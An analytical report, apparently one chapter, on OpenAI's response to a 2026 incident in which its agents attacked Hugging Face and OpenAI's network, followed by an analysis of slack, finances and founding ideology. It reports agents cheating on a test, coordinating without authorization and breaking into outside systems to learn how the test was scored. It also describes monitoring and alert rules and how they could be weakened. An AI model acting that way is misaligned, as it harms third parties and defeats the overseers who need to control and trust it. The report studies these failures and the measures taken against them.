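Two researchers from METR, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and one from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They describe the arrangement in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

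The review better explained why the agents attacked. On 21 July, OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers reached by cheating. Storing the answers more securely would therefore not have removed their reason to attack. OpenAI included METR's explanation of the motive in its own August account.

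The terms of the review excluded most questions about OpenAI itself. The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about which models took part and what they did, said and reasoned. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the misbehavior during training in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans for preventing another incident.

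A day before the agreement, METR had published its own list of what such an investigation might cover. The agreement left out three items on that list: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. An outsider would most need these three to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the cause. OpenAI asked for one addition, on whether the test itself had contributed.

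OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the models' raw reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

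The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and described other agents' behavior too charitably, and it could not rule out that the agents had lied. The researchers also wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

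Even with these limits, the review is hard to reconcile with threat rigidity, because OpenAI let outsiders look at unflattering records while its own investigation was still going on. But the outsiders learned much more about OpenAI's models than about the company.

### Pausing training and restarting it

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest list of what the company paused. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored code execution in a more restricted form fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial, error and reward, on its latest models intended for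 release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI never announced a halt to all training, and it continued smaller training runs and tests while its largest run was paused. Some headlines suggested broader pauses. In its 26 August summary, OpenAI wrote that it had also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It did not say how many people it moved or for how long.

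OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after it published its technical report. Even if the hold began on the day OpenAI linked its models to the attack, it lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the run restarted because new safety and security requirements were in place, though some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. In August, OpenAI had said it also wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It did not say which results had satisfied it, and METR's agreement did not cover the question. Outsiders therefore have little way of telling how demanding this condition was.

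### Which measures were about Astra

OpenAI took some of its August measures because of Astra, a model it was preparing for release, rather than because of the July incident. Late on 6 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security for Astra, monitoring of all its work as an agent, and a pause in any internal use that did not meet the new standard.

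OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development. A White House official said the company had volunteered its plans to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI would probably have had to take many of its August measures even without the Hugging Face attack. The 2025 version of its framework, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for one at the "Critical" level. The August measures applied that rule for the first time. They are some evidence that the framework worked, but not that OpenAI learned anything from the July incident.

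The incident and Astra's abilities are less separate than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI describes them as separate developments and says that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But according to the technical report, OpenAI found that a different unreleased model from Astra's family took part in the attack on the company's own network on 19 July. OpenAI's explanation of the two-week pause has also varied. On 18 August it cited both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down, while on 1 September it said the pause was a response to the incident and had held up some of Astra's training.

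By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. One of the tests it cited was based on the July attack. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting security systems nearby, to see whether they would attack those systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet.

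OpenAI planned to release Astra in stages. Most of its abilities would become available soon, while advanced hacking work would go first to a small group of testers and then to a wider program for people who defend computer systems. By October, outside researchers were publishing tests of the model under the name GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, the research group Epoch AI was comparing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with rival models. Despite the delay, OpenAI released two versions of its most dangerous model that autumn.

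### The thirty-minute rule

The measure most clearly linked to the incident is a rule about alerts. Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of models its staff were using and of models in its biggest training runs, because it considered these the riskiest. It did not monitor the tests in which the attack began. Since August, it has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or testing that involves tools.

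Detectors inside the model run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

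On 27 June the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule shifts the burden of proof by requiring them to have a reason to continue. NASA's managers had shifted it the other way the night before the Challenger launch.

The rule would also be fast enough if the monitors worked. OpenAI aims to send an alert within half an hour of the system detecting a problem, so a pause should follow within about an hour. METR found that in July over 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message, and the attack on Hugging Face began about three days later.

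The rule's weak point is deciding which alerts count as severe. In late August OpenAI was still listing the behaviors that would trigger each level of response. Its examples included attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, which together describe the June events fairly well. It was also working out who could stop a run and who could approve a restart, and building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered a page. The rule could still fail if staff got used to alerts and graded them as less serious, much as NASA's engineers got used to burned seals.

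### The Preparedness team and the October dismissals

While OpenAI was tightening its procedures, it also reorganized the staff who apply them. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for each type of risk report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

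The two versions differ more on what to call the arrangement than on the arrangement itself. In both, separate senior staff are responsible for biological and hacking risks, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not dispute that these people work within existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, left in July as OpenAI moved safety work back into its research organization.

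Threat rigidity does not explain this well, because it predicts that authority will become more concentrated. OpenAI did centralize its response to incidents, but it seems to have spread out the job of judging how dangerous a model is. There is a reasonable case for this, since people who work next to the engineers may notice problems sooner, and a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them. But it may also leave nobody with all the evidence, and the warnings in May and June had already failed to reach the right people.

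The reorganization may also have had little to do with the incident. OpenAI was preparing to go public and replacing several senior executives, and the Financial Times reported that it described the changes as streamlining. Like the hospital executives who used the doctors' strike to make cuts, OpenAI's leaders may have been carrying out plans they already had.

The October dismissals are more directly connected to the July incident. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the company's account that an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the three had shared or with whom.

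The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI attributed the dismissal to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

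Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have broken a rule about confidential material while doing work OpenAI had asked for, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule more strictly because the information was embarrassing. Outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the researchers shared.

If other employees conclude that they can lose their jobs for talking to an outside investigator, OpenAI and its reviewers will hear less from them, even if the company had good grounds in these three cases. This would be the narrowing of information that Staw, Sandelands and Dutton described, almost three months after the attack. So far the evidence for it is the researchers' own fear, which may be well informed, rather than any measurement of how much employees are willing to report.

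### What still stood at the end of the year

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, is the company's latest broad statement of its practices before December. By then, OpenAI was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal tool use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That goes further than the August rule, which covered all tool use only for Astra. The table sorts the main measures by the reason OpenAI gave and by how long they seem meant to last.

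| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave | Kind | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the main model and locking away its weights | Incident | Temporary measure | Still locked away in late August |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Incident, and in one account Astra too | Temporary measure | Over by 18 August |
| Hold on the largest training run | Incident and Astra | Temporary measure | Ended 28 August |
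| Moving staff to safety and security | Incident | Unclear | No figures or end date |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools | Incident | Lasting procedure | In force and wider by 18 November |
| Thirty-minute rule | Incident | Lasting procedure | In force in August, with no announced withdrawal |
| Stronger isolation and limits on internet access | Incident and Astra | Lasting procedure | In force on 18 November |
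| Strictest security for Astra and hacking-related work | Astra | Lasting procedure | In force in August |
| Delayed and staged release of Astra | Astra | Temporary measure | Model released by autumn |
| Rewriting the Preparedness Framework | Incident and Astra | Promised procedure | Announced 18 August, completion unconfirmed |
| Treating isolation alone as insufficient | Incident | Changed assumption | Restated 18 November |

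The measures that delayed OpenAI the most were the first it ended. We would expect this from a company absorbing the incident, although a pause for repairs should end once the repairs are done. The monitoring is better evidence of adaptation because it responds to something that went wrong, uses computing power every day, and was extended by OpenAI after the pressure had eased.

The rewritten framework should count as weaker evidence of adaptation until OpenAI publishes it. On 18 August the company said only that it would "evolve" the document to cover training as well as release. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) links the change to Astra nearing the Critical threshold, so even a finished version would be only partly a response to the July incident. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to approve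 Astra's release.

OpenAI does seem to have changed at least one assumption. Before July, it considered tests in an isolated environment safe enough to run without the monitoring it used elsewhere. It now says isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model, and it requires evidence of alignment throughout training, even for models it never plans to release. In Argyris's terms, this is double-loop learning. Some of the change was already under way, since OpenAI says it was developing many of its methods for meeting the higher alignment standards well before the incident.

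OpenAI's search for solutions was limited, roughly as Cyert and March would have predicted. It started with the broken test environment, then turned to monitoring and the rewards that had taught its models to cheat. For example, it is training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible. It did not, at least publicly, reconsider whether to keep building more capable models at about the same pace. It also expects those models to be part of the remedy, and wrote in August that it expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

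## Slack: the money, computing power and staff time a firm can spare

OpenAI wrote at the time that its August measures to secure its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many projects were still waiting to move to safer systems, and safety and alignment work had priority. A developer with nothing to spare would have had to drop products or find new money before it could do the same. Slack therefore limits how much a developer can change after an incident. It is less clear whether more slack makes change more likely, because a company can also use its reserves to wait until the trouble passes.

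### What counts as slack

Most definitions of slack go back to Cyert and March's 1963 book. They described a firm as a coalition whose members each have to get enough out of it to stay. In the definition that Suzuki quotes, slack is the difference between the firm's resources and "the payments required to maintain the coalition". If a developer pays $500,000 a year to an engineer who would have stayed for $400,000, the extra $100,000 is slack, although it appears in the accounts as ordinary salary.

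Later researchers sorted slack by how easily managers can get at it, and settled on a few accounting ratios to measure it.

| Kind | What it consists of | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Cash, and securities the firm can sell quickly | Current assets divided by debts due within a year |
| Recoverable, or absorbed | Overhead, such as extra staff and generous budgets | Sales and administration costs as a share of sales |
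| Potential | The ability to borrow or to sell new shares | Debt divided by shareholders' equity |

These ratios are crude measures of slack. High administration costs may mean a firm has people to spare or that it is badly run, and low debt may mean nobody will lend to it. None of the three ratios measures computing power, which an AI developer needs for almost everything it does.

Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati used a more direct measure in the 1990s. They asked managers how much their department's output would suffer over the next year if a sudden development took 10 percent of their staff's time for unrelated work. They asked the same about losing 10 percent of the budget. The smaller the expected loss of output, the more slack the department has. The question suits AI developers well because an incident has a similar effect, taking people and machines away from their existing work.

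### Two opposite effects

*The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley et al., 2010) describes two schools of thought. One holds that slack helps a firm by providing resources for experiments, reducing conflict among its members and cushioning it against shocks. The other holds that slack lets managers tolerate a strategy or structure that no longer fits, because the firm can absorb the inefficiency.

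The same reserves can help a developer adapt to an incident or absorb it. A developer with large reserves can stop a training run for two months while its researchers find out why a model misbehaved. It can also refund angry customers, settle lawsuits and carry on as before. Memorial used its reserves to absorb a shock when it paid idle staff through the hospital strike.

Nohria and Gulati tried to reconcile the two schools in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (1996). They argued that departments with little slack avoid any experiment that might fail, while departments with a great deal of it lose discipline over the projects they fund, so innovation should be highest somewhere in between. Survey data from 264 departments of two multinational companies fitted this inverted U. Researchers test for such a curve by adding the square of slack to the statistical model. A positive coefficient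 on slack and a negative one on its square mean that each extra unit helps less than the one before and eventually does harm. In a follow-up article, Nohria and Gulati (1997) attribute the harm to complacency and lax controls.

The curve does not seem to be a general law. *Organizational slack*, which covers 529 Taiwanese technology companies from 1997 to 2005, found a U-shaped relationship between slack and performance, meaning that in some circumstances firms did better with a lot of slack or very little than with a moderate amount. *Organizational Slack in the Global Information Technology Industry* found that slack reduced growth and profit. Both studies measured business performance rather than innovation, so they don't directly contradict Nohria and Gulati, but they make it hard to name a best amount of slack.

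The 1996 survey is at most weak evidence about how a developer would respond to an incident. It compared departments during ordinary business, and nothing in its design suggests that any were recovering from a disaster. A change in safety practice also differs from a new product because it may slow the department down and earn nothing. Still, the survey gives a reason to doubt that the richest developer will learn the most.

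### Money and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose compared the finances of 35 large US airlines with their safety records from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, and the pattern was clearest among the smaller carriers. Airlines short of money may cut maintenance, training or experienced staff. Bad management may also cause both losses and accidents, and a study of this type has trouble ruling that out.

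Peter Madsen, who also worked on the airline near-miss study, found a more complicated pattern in *Perils and Profits* (2013). Among US airlines from 1990 to 2007, accidents and incidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and less likely when profits were well above or below it. A manager just short of a target can reach it by postponing some safety spending, and one just over it can stay there the same way. A manager far above the target has no need to do this, and one far below cannot close the gap that way and may look for bigger changes.

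The strongest evidence that money itself matters comes from Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). It found that injury rates at US companies rose with debt and with unexpected drops in cash flow, and fell when companies came into extra cash. Some of that cash came from causes unrelated to how well a company ran its factories, such as a 2004 law that temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits brought home. This makes bad management a much less likely explanation than it is for the airlines. Workplace injuries are also common enough to count, whereas a large airline may go years without a serious accident.

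All three studies are about prevention in normal years. They suggest that a developer under financial strain will probably have more failures, and that one trying to hit a quarterly target perhaps will too. They can't show what a company does after a single very large failure, when managers, customers and regulators are all watching safety. An airline that would cut maintenance in a normal year might spend heavily on it the month after a crash, then cut it again later.

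### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft's 2002 response to its security failures is a closer precedent. In 2001, a self-spreading program called Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, according to eWeek, and another, Nimda, followed. Then, within months of Windows XP's release, somebody found a major vulnerability in it, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014). On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed all employees telling them to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose between the two.

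In February the Windows Division stopped writing new code for the next server version of Windows. Directions on Microsoft (2002) described this as a one-month suspension for training and a review of existing code, but it lasted about two months. InternetNews reported in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* that more than 8,500 engineers put their work on hold, and that Gates told customers in July the effort had cost over $100 million so far that year. Most of that was the cost of the halt itself, according to Fisher's *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (2002).

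For 8,500 engineers, $100 million is about $12,000 each for two months, a rate of about $70,000 a year, so the figure probably covers little besides pay and leaves out whatever Microsoft lost by shipping products late. Microsoft could still easily afford it. Its revenue that financial year was about $28 billion, so $100 million was less than a day and a half of sales, and it had more than $38 billion in cash and short-term investments.

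The engineers already had work to do before February. Microsoft had slack because it could do without their normal output for two months, which is close to what Nohria and Gulati's question measures. Its dominance in desktop software helped, since few customers would change operating systems because the next server version was late.

Microsoft's money allowed it to stop Windows development once Gates had decided to, but slack can't explain the timing. Microsoft was also very rich in May 2000, when the "I Love You" worm spread through its email software, and it did not stop Windows development then. By early 2002, customers had become angrier and some of the preparation had been done. Two Microsoft engineers had published a book on writing secure code the month before Gates's email.

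Several changes outlasted the halt. New developers had to take the security training within 30 days of joining, and Microsoft built a tool that checked code for errors, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*. Every product went through a security review before release. In 2003 the company began issuing security fixes on a set day each month, and in 2008 it published the development process that had grown out of the effort, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). In Meyer's terms this was a fairly deep adaptation, because security now sometimes took priority over features.

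The benefits took longer to appear. In Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003), the security specialist Russ Cooper still wanted Microsoft to do more. Ten days after the article appeared, the Slammer worm spread around the world through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had issued a fix six months earlier, but many customers had not installed it. In 2014 Route Fifty reported fewer vulnerabilities in Microsoft's operating systems, but Microsoft had done twelve years of further work since the original halt, so it is hard to say how much the halt contributed.

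An AI developer could halt work as Microsoft did more easily than it could get the same result. Microsoft's engineers were looking for types of error that security researchers already understood, in code they could read. Nobody can read through a model's weights in the same way to find the tendency that made it attack another company. Pausing new training for two months may give researchers time, but that time is much less useful if they don't know what to do with it.

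### Anthropic's cash and OpenAI's losses

Frontier developers now have far more money than Microsoft had in 2002, but their expenses are also far larger. The two whose finances are best known are in very different positions.

Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the October prospectus for its public share offering. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) also reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. In November, Anthropic received another $91.6 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a private sale to other technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That puts its reserves near $240 billion.

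OpenAI has large cash reserves but is spending them quickly. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Zhao (赵) reports in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元*, using accounts obtained by the Financial Times, that the company had roughly $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and then raised $122 billion. If investors have paid all of that $122 billion, OpenAI should finish 2026 with about $100 billion, not counting any newer funding.

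| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate cash, late 2026 | $240 billion | $100 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest quarterly operating loss, including pay in shares | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Access to new money | Shares trade on Nasdaq | Private; no credit rating; still closing a $20 billion round |

If each company lost a third of its revenue for a year after a serious incident and could not cut its costs, Anthropic would lose about $23 billion, less than a tenth of its cash. OpenAI would lose about $13 billion, on top of the $40 billion it already expects to use in 2027. Both could survive the year, but OpenAI would have used about half its cash and would need investors much sooner. Anthropic could afford either to stop and rebuild its safety practices or to change nothing.

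Both companies have less money to spare than their cash totals suggest, because both have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments run from $542 billion to roughly $800 billion, depending on which contracts and leases they include. Tully estimates $630 billion, spread over many years, of which Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70 percent). Most of Anthropic's customers, however, can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). An incident that drove them away would leave Anthropic paying for computing power it could not sell. OpenAI has $750 billion in commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

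Borrowing power and the ability to sell shares are the least dependable forms of slack, since they last only as long as investors are willing to lend or buy. OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that it cut the target to about $20 billion in October, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that by early December it had secured about $11 billion and postponed its public offering to the first half of 2027. Anthropic completed its share sale during the same slump, but at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the nearly $2 trillion that analysts had expected.

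Investors complained mainly about OpenAI's opaque finances and the speed of its spending, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. The wider fall reflected worries about AI spending and regulation. So the Hugging Face attack does not seem to have reduced OpenAI's slack much. A worse incident might do so. If it frightened investors away from AI companies in general, developers, including those whose models were not involved, would find it hardest to raise money just when they had the most to repair.

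Going public also adds pressure to meet financial targets, which the cash figures don't show. Anthropic now has to report results to shareholders every quarter, and OpenAI has told investors it expects revenue to triple next year to about $105 billion. If Madsen's finding about airlines also applies to AI developers, the danger for either company will be greatest in a quarter when it is close to its target and could reach it by postponing some safety work.

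### Rich in cash, short of computing power

Developers can't quickly turn money into computing power, because chips and electricity are scarce and data centers are booked years ahead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the capacity Anthropic has reserved will only become available between 2028 and 2031. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion worth of capacity through 2029 from SpaceX, the parent company of its competitor xAI. Anthropic's other main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build AI products, and the prospectus warns that they might put their own needs first.

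Anthropic is therefore rich in cash and short of computing power. If it wanted to double the number of machines it uses for safety testing next month, it would probably have to take them from training or from customers, however much cash it had. SpaceX is closer to the opposite, with enough computing power to rent out a great deal of it. But once it has signed the contracts, SpaceX would have to break an agreement or wait for one to end before using that capacity for its own safety work.

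When a developer pauses a training run, it can use the chips to test models or serve customers until the run resumes. If many paying customers are waiting, the pause may even bring in money in the short term, but the developer takes a loss later because its next model is late.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring continually uses computing power. OpenAI's 20 percent estimate applies only to the inference (the computing that models do to produce text and actions) that it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats the estimate as a fifth of an entire computing cluster, which is too high even in the extreme case.

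Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, C, and a share s of its useful work needs monitoring at an extra cost of 20 percent. The useful work it can do, W, and the monitoring together have to fit within C:

W + 0.2sW = C, so W = C / (1 + 0.2s)

The developer gives up 4.8 percent of its useful work if a quarter of the work needs monitoring, 9.1 percent if half does, and 16.7 percent if all of it does.

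A single training run works the same way. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks count as inference, but the weight updates that follow do not. If the attempts use 60 percent of the computing power, monitoring them adds 12 percent to the total, so a 60-day run on the same machines takes about 67 days. OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

The financial cost of monitoring is modest. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025, most of it probably for training, according to Zhao. If half of that had been inference that needed monitoring, a 20% overhead would have added about $1.1 billion, a small fraction of the $45 billion in cash the company expects to use this year. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has said it will not pass the cost on to customers. A developer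 with spare machines would barely notice the overhead, but one that already uses every chip has to decide which research or customers will get less computing power.

Long-term monitoring may use more computing power than a dramatic pause. Stopping all of a developer's machines for two weeks would waste 3.8 percent of a year's computing power, while monitoring a quarter of the work takes 4.8 percent every year. OpenAI's two-week pause affected only some of its training, so it used up a smaller share than a full stop would have. Managers looking for savings a year after an incident can still cut the monitoring, but they can't recover anything from the pause.

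Companies often fail to protect resources they have set aside for work with no immediate return. 3M has let employees spend 15 percent of their paid time on side projects since 1948, but few other companies have kept up a similar policy, and even Google has wavered over its 20 percent rule, according to the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*. OpenAI has had this problem with computing power. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the capacity it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control much more capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

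The monitoring rule is better protected than that promise because it applies to each run. Researchers who want to train a model with tools must also find computing power for the monitor, so the safety team doesn't have to ask for it. The researchers could still reduce the computing power that monitoring uses, for example by having the monitor send fewer cases to the more powerful systems that investigate them. The monitor would then catch less, though the rule would look the same to outsiders.

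## Founding ideology: what a firm believes it is for

Researchers' beliefs about what their company is for partly determine whether they protect their monitoring or quietly trim it. Founding ideology is the set of shared beliefs about a firm's purpose and proper conduct that date from its early years. In Meyer's main hospital study, ideology predicted responses to the strike better than slack did. AI developers have written a good deal about their founding ideologies in charters, mission statements and share prospectuses, so outsiders can compare what they promised with what they did.

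### Why early beliefs last

The classic account is *Social Structure and Organizations*, a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. He noticed that organizations of one type tend to appear in waves and to keep features of the period in which they began. In 1950, for example, industries older than the factory still relied more on unpaid family members than industries that arose later. An old arrangement may last because it is still the most efficient, because competition is too weak to force a change, or because members defend it out of tradition, interest or belief. Later researchers called this lasting effect of the founding period "imprinting".

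AI developers face real competition, so a founding belief that costs money will probably last only if people inside the company defend it. The best evidence on what happens when managers drop founding beliefs comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley from 1994. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that the researchers listed 676 firms, most of them no more than ten years old, and wrote to 250, of which 109 agreed to take part. Later rounds raised the total to more than 150. The researchers asked each founder whether he or she had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present. The answers fell into five main types.

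| Model | Why people stay | Whom the firm hires | What keeps the work on track | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with specific skills | Peers and culture | 49 |
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit in | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with specific skills | Formal procedures | 8 |
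| Autocracy | Money | People with specific skills | Direct oversight | 5 |

Another 70 founders mixed elements of these models. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) found in *The Road Taken* that, among the first 100 firms, the founder's model shaped which personnel policies a firm adopted later and how soon it hired a full-time personnel manager.

About half the firms had moved away from the founder's model by the time the researchers arrived. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, followed all the firms until June 2001 and found that those that had changed models failed at about three times the rate of the others. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the model made no noticeable difference to the failure rate. *Labor Pains* offers a reason. More employees left after a change of model, especially the longest-serving ones,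 and their departure slowed revenue growth. The researchers called this "old guard disenchantment".

The tripling is a rough figure because only 28 of the 154 firms in that analysis failed. The published estimate is compatible with anything from a 1.2-fold to a ninefold increase. The study's most quoted result, that none of the 11 firms founded on the commitment model failed, is even weaker. At the overall failure rate of 18 percent, 11 firms picked at random would all survive about 11 percent of the time.

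Trouble at a firm may also have caused both the change of model and the failure. Rigoglioso (2007), in Stanford's summary of the research, reports that firms sometimes imposed tighter controls under pressure from investors when money was short. Hannan and colleagues reply that, of the factors they measured, only industry, revenue and age predicted a change of model, and they say they controlled for all three. The stock market also valued the firms that had changed about the same as the others on their first day of trading, which would be odd if they were already visibly weaker. This makes a hidden cause less likely, but the sample is too small to rule one out.

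The Stanford researchers measured beliefs about employment, whereas a developer's ideology is mostly about what AI is for. The two overlap because many AI researchers chose their employer for its mission, so changing the mission changes the terms on which they agreed to work. Several such employees left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling more capable AI, left in 2024 with a warning that the company was putting growth ahead of safety, as The Decoder recounts.

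OpenAI has grown enormously since, so the Stanford finding about business failure doesn't apply to it. The finding about who leaves may matter more. A company can prosper after losing the employees who care most about a founding belief, but it will then have fewer people to insist on a deep response when something goes wrong.

### Shared beliefs in place of rules

Meyer's companion paper on the hospitals, which linked harmonious beliefs with simple structures, helps explain what a developer loses when those people leave. Meyer looked for ideology in stories, language and ceremonies as well as in stated beliefs, and concluded that it can replace formal structure, because people who already agree on what to do need fewer rules and committees. Memorial, the thrifty hospital that kept its idle staff on the payroll, was an example. Structure could also shape beliefs, since an elaborate structure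 gives departments separate interests to fight over, and 19 hospitals are too few to establish which influences the other.

A small laboratory whose members all fear the same outcome can rely on its engineers to speak up and its managers to listen. After it hires thousands of people who joined for other reasons, a smaller share of the staff has that fear, and there may be no written rule to make up for this. OpenAI's staff seem to have been in this position on 27 June 2026, when they let the hacking test continue. The thirty-minute rule OpenAI adopted afterwards takes the place of a judgment that colleagues might once have shared, and it works even if they disagree.

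### Betrayals and accidents

Companies are ashamed of only some of their failures, and which ones may depend on what employees think the company is for. If a company's model breaks into another firm's computers, employees who think their company exists to prevent harm from AI will probably see the break-in as a betrayal of that purpose and want to know how it could have happened. Employees who think it exists to give everyone access to AI may see a harmful accident in pursuit of a good goal. They might feel worse about locking customers out for three months while colleagues investigate.

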